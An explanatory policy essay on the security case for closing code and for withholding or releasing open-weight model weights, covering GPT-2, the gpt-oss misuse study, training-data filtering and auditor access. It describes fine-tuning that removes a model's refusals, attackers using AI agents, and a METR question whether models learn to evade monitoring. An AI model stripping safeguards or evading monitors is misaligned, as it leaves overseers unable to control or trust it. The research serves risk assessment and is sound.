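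Pennarun proposes having AI do more of the sorting. A model would review each proposed change and send its objections back to the contributor, perhaps several times, and a maintainer would see only the changes that passed. Programmers also use models to write repairs. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had repaired more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic sells the product, and a repair can introduce new faults, but it plausibly attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code with their own staff, while most open-source repairs wait for volunteers. Paid staff make the difference even when the code is public. Mozilla repaired the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which is open-source, because it employs people to do so.

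The government guidance tells organisations to staff a system properly or retire it. It allows them to close code only as an exception, and only once the system meets a minimum standard, which includes a named owner, a contact for security reports and agreed deadlines for repairs. These rules seem too strict for the first few weeks of an emergency. A hospital can't switch off its booking system while it recruits. If a serious fault is known and the repair isn't ready, hiding the affected repository for a fortnight does little harm and may help.

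But this argument only supports closing particular repositories until particular repairs are finished. It doesn't apply to page designs or statistical code, and it gets weaker the longer the repairs are delayed. Saif Abed, a security consultant who called NHS England's decision a "sensible temporary step" in Digital Health News, expected it to be followed by a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to reduce it. Without those, closing a repository mainly prevents outsiders from telling the team about faults in its code.

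### Attacks in autumn 2026

Speed matters because attackers were already quick to exploit vulnerabilities. For those exploited in 2023, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated an average of five days between the patch's release and exploitation, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Publishing a patch can help attackers, since the difference between the old and new versions shows where the fault was. This is a disadvantage of open development for software that users install themselves. It matters less for a service like Cal.com's, where the company can update its own servers before it publishes the change.

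On 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described what had happened since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined software designed to test an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

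The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise have lacked. The main victims were organisations that had neglected basic precautions. This fits the government guidance better than NHS England's policy, because hiding source code doesn't help an organisation that hasn't patched a well-known flaw in someone else's software. Some attackers may also read public repositories, and the pattern could change as models improve. So far, though, updating systems quickly appears to be the most useful response to AI-assisted attacks.

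### Closing code and withholding a model

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private in the same spring that NHS England and Cal.com closed their code, and all three cited security. The decisions protect different people. Attackers can use a booking system's source mainly against that system and others that share its code. If the owner hides the source but leaves a fault in place, the patients and customers whose data the system holds bear the risk and lose the chance that an outsider will warn them. A model that finds vulnerabilities can be used against almost any software, so withholding it can protect third parties while they make repairs.

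Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, and companies without access had to defend their code with weaker tools. Still, a team looking for faults in its own program can do a fair amount with another model, but it needs the program's source code. Hiding source code and withholding a model therefore need separate justifications.

Withholding a model also works only until someone else publishes a similar one. Kimmich and John cite a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four or five months earlier. If that gap had held, anyone could have downloaded a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview by the autumn, while most of the faults it had found in public code still had no known fix.

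## Releasing the weights of highly capable models

Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview private has a precedent in OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject and would run on an ordinary laptop today. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and abusive posts and spam produced in bulk. That February, OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, as well as the training data and code.

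OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure that delaying the release was right. It knew that other researchers could build an equivalent model, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It then released larger versions, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

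Outside partners studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but considered this too unreliable to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine-written and human-written posts, it correctly flags 95 posts and wrongly flags 495.

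At the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The evidence fits two explanations, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the delay helped. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the institute now called Ai2, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create the first ones.

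### OpenAI's misuse test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two models. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is of limited use because an attacker can retrain the model not to refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as the attacker. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

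Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it less capable. The researchers then trained copies to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

| Tests | Misuse-trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
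|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Worse or no better | Not compared |

None of the models broke into the simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI's policy defines a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the model trained for misuse did not reach that level.

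The test had several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues describe themselves. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work. The researchers also did not give the other open-weight models the same misuse training, so those models looked weaker than an attacker could make them. This last weakness exaggerates the risk gpt-oss added, while the first two may understate what it could do.

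The comparison with o3 was also less reassuring than it looked, because a month earlier OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) highlights a test of practical biological knowledge on which gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model. The best models on that test, open and closed, scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. How reassuring this is depends on whether gpt-oss is compared with other models or with what a novice could do before any of them existed.

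### What sets weights apart from ordinary code

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) names five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get them, users can modify them more freely, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. The developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies and, by default, cannot see how people use the model.

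Ordinary code is also hard to withdraw once published, but repairs usually reach the people who need them, because a vulnerability in a library puts its users at risk and gives them good reason to install the new version. When a model helps people plan attacks, the developer can publish a safer version, but the attackers have no reason to install it.

An attacker doesn't need the skill to remove the safeguards, since one capable person can do it and share the result. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace and colleagues note. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for harmless purposes, and Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that standard tests often miss the change. Hugging Face and similar websites could look for dangerous versions, but there are thousands of them, and testing how each responds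 to tampering takes a lot of computing power, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

A licence can forbid misuse but is hard to enforce against someone the developer can't identify. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users get round the safeguards of closed models too, and that some companies sell a fine-tuning service that can undo safety training. Restricted weights can also leak, as happened in March 2023 with Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant only for approved researchers. But a company that runs its own model can at least close an account or change a filter once it discovers misuse.

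The properties of open weights that worry critics also produce most of the benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model runs on their phones. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and keep the version they studied.

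Open weights also spread power. They let users, rather than only the developer, decide what a model may discuss. They also let a small company download a model instead of paying to train one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 computing prices. Defenders of open weights can fairly object when a risk assessment counts the harm a release might cause but not what people lose if the developer withholds the weights.

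### Kapoor's six steps

Marginal risk is how much releasing a model's weights adds to the harm people could already do. Many arguments about open weights are flawed because they cite the harm a model can do but leave out what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk and apply them to several kinds of misuse. The table gives their answers for one kind, using a model to search software for vulnerabilities.

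| Step | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find faults they can exploit |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have fuzz testing and other automated tools |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Owners run the same tools, pay for reports of faults and protect systems in several layers |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way with an open model |
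| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against it | Owners can use the models too, and know their own systems better |
| 6. State the assumptions | Owners will keep their access to the best tools and will invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They added that closing the models would not have helped much, since a company can't easily tell whether a search for faults comes from a criminal or an owner.

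The answer to step 4 has changed since then, because some of the attackers in the NCSC's November 2026 report used open models, though without gaining new abilities. The assumption in step 6 is also weaker now, because most small companies had no access to Mythos. The method is still useful, but its result applies only at the time of the assessment, and the weights remain available long afterwards.

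The same six steps gave a very different result for faked sexual images of real people, where Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and documented harm. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open image models let people without any skill produce them and could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Many of the models ran on a laptop or phone, so nobody could stop their spread. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against specially tailored models and the websites that distributed the pictures.

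Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps in their method. Defenders of open weights often cite this finding, with some justification, since those studies on their own did not show that open models had increased the danger. But the finding doesn't show that the models were safe. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when a release is irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

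### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk depends on what one compares the new model with, and each release can become the baseline for the next. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small increase of 0.19 over the 774-million version as a reason for releasing the full model. The increase over the 355-million version, which it had released in May, was 0.84.

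Suppose the yearly risk of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1%, and each new open-weight model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6% (1% × 1.1^10).

The problem can arise even if the released models are equally strong. Suppose that one suitable model would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, that a second would add nothing, and that two developers each release one. Each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would leave the risk at 2%. Together the two releases have doubled the risk, even though the marginal risk of each, given the other, is zero.

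*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total danger rises unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's policy allows such comparisons.

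*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one. A developer deciding about one model can reasonably respond that if an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives people of its benefits. But a government has to consider all the releases together, so it needs a baseline that stays the same from year to year. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers assess absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

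### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, where an attacker may be able to recover it. Some developers have tried to keep that knowledge out of the training data. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released with open weights in 2025, learned from the genomes of a wide range of organisms. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses.

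Later that year, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues tested how durable this protection was and found that further training restored part of the missing ability. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, the retrained model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is weak, but it means a user with enough expertise can partly reverse the exclusion. The exclusion also affects well-intentioned users, such as vaccine researchers, who may need a model that works well on human viruses.

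O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough experiment with language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that removed text on hazardous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power. The models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology and about as well as the other models on unrelated subjects.

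The researchers then tried to train the filtered models on the kind of material that had been removed. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of hazardous text. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times the resistance achieved by safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training text, so an attacker with more text and money might get further. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies with a question.

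The amount of training data a developer removes seems to matter a great deal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. They found no clear difference, so a model can apparently learn a subject quite well from half the usual text.

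Filtering the training data is therefore the most promising safeguard for open weights so far, at least against attackers with limited means. Outsiders can't easily check the filtering unless the developer publishes the training data. Publishing the exact list of excluded material would make checking easier, but an attacker could use the list to see what to put back.

### A framework for deciding on release

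In November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which gives detailed guidance on decisions about releasing model weights. The framework begins with the benefits of release, grouped under outside scrutiny, research, wider use and the spread of power. It then sets out four questions to ask about each model.

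| Dimension | Question | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where will people use the model, and under what oversight? | Anyone can use it anywhere, so oversight varies widely |
| Threat source | Who could cause harm with it? | Ordinary users and well-funded experts all get it at once |
| Enabling capability | What harm could it make possible? | The answer depends on the most an expert could get out of the weights |
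| Societal resilience | How well can society prevent the harm or recover from it? | Defenders get the model too, but may adapt more slowly than attackers |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. A developer should therefore treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Whether a model is acceptable can also change over time. For example, an unacceptable model could become acceptable if companies that make DNA to order began checking every order for dangerous sequences.

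The recommended steps follow the model from planning to use:

1. Before training, filter the data, and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
2. Before release, simulate attacks on the weights, give auditors full access, and compare the model with what is already available.
3. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
4. Release the weights of a green model fully. Release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one.
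5. Publish documentation with the weights, then watch the modified versions that appear on public websites.

Z.AI used a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people could use it through the company's servers, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety tests were complete. Each stage gave more people access to the same model, so the early testers examined the one that the public eventually got. GPT-2's staged release had instead introduced a larger model at each stage.

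The framework's main problem is that it relies on "holistic judgment" to combine the four dimensions. It takes its red lines from a companion document but gives no formula for how much a weakness in one dimension should count. Two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would have trouble showing that either was wrong. Other companies' policies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify.

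Societal resilience is particularly hard to judge because people anywhere in the world can download the model. A developer may have a rich country's defences in mind, while the first serious attack happens in a poor one. Tse and colleagues also leave out the risk of people losing control of a model, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. Some critics of open weights would want the burden of proof reversed for a danger that nobody could undo. Z.AI has a commercial interest in guidance that allows open releases, though its framework is more demanding than most developers' policies.

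### The shrinking gap and the debate in Washington

Developers of closed models can no longer assume that open ones are far behind. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By September 2026 the average lag was about four months, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Mozilla, whose own calculation gave a similar result. The gap still varies by task. In one test of finding several facts in a very long text, a closed Google model scored 89% and an open DeepSeek model 41%.

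The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is a little longer than the four or five months that Kimmich and John quoted, but down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, the institute warns that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Open-source maintainers were completing three repairs a day for Anthropic's project, which would amount to about 360 in four months.

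Companies keep releasing new open-weight models. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, The Next Web reported. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

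The US government has considered restricting open weights several times. In July 2024, an agency of the Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not justify limits and recommended monitoring the risks in case that changed. A year later, President Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. Washington debated a ban in late summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for openness. Congress is now considering broader proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before an advanced model's release. The government would have to block an open-weight model before anyone downloaded it.

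Opponents of a ban can point out that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. An American ban on releasing weights would leave the Chinese models available, and a ban on using them would mostly affect people who obey the law. American companies and researchers would then depend more on a few closed providers, or on foreign models that they had no part in designing.

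Supporters of restrictions can reply that the models that matter most are those held by the leading American laboratories, which are stronger than any released openly. A rule could keep their weights from circulating while people strengthen their defences, and even a few months' delay would help if defenders used it. China's developers may also have reasons to accept limits, as Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 suggests. Both sides rely on predictions about how other countries would respond, and neither has much evidence for them. A rule that applied only to models above a tested level of danger would avoid many of the drawbacks of a general ban, but it would need a test that people trust.

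### Access for chosen auditors

A developer can also keep the weights private and let selected outsiders examine them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than send questions to a model. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a question are most likely to produce a failure, look for the cause inside the model, and fine-tune it to see whether it has hidden dangerous abilities. Reading the training data and the developer's internal documents also helps them ask better questions and trace some faults to their source.

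Until OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, only OpenAI could retrain the model and measure the result, as the misuse test required. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless the developer lets them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection, so that the weights stay under the developer's control.

When the evaluation organisation METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it wanted to know whether further training was making OpenAI's models behave better or only teaching them to evade the monitoring system. METR (2026) concluded that tests before release could not answer this, because the answer "requires deep access to internal systems".

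OpenAI says it has allowed some outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later the company announced that outside groups could test its models during training, and that it was talking to two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, observed that in the announcement OpenAI named no partner, set no terms of access and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

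Testing during training could find problems while they are still easy to correct, and it would let auditors compare successive versions of a model. But the developer chooses the auditors, decides what they see and can end their access, so auditors who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. METR accepts that companies should check reports for confidential information, and it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review was for this purpose. Such an understanding gives an auditor little protection if the company later objects to a conclusion.

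Funding creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic announced in September that it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet.

Open weights avoid these conflicts. Anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss can test it for years and publish the results without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI cannot withdraw downloaded copies, whether a critic or an attacker holds them. This is a strong argument for releasing a model whose misuse would do limited harm. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, giving access only to chosen auditors is probably better, provided that the developer cannot dismiss them at will.

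Brundage et al. (2026) note that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, as AI developers do theirs, but the law requires financial audits and sets rules for them. A similar law for AI could guarantee auditors access for a fixed period, limit what the developer may remove from their reports, and have a regulator or a shared fund pay them. European law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, whether or not they release the weights.
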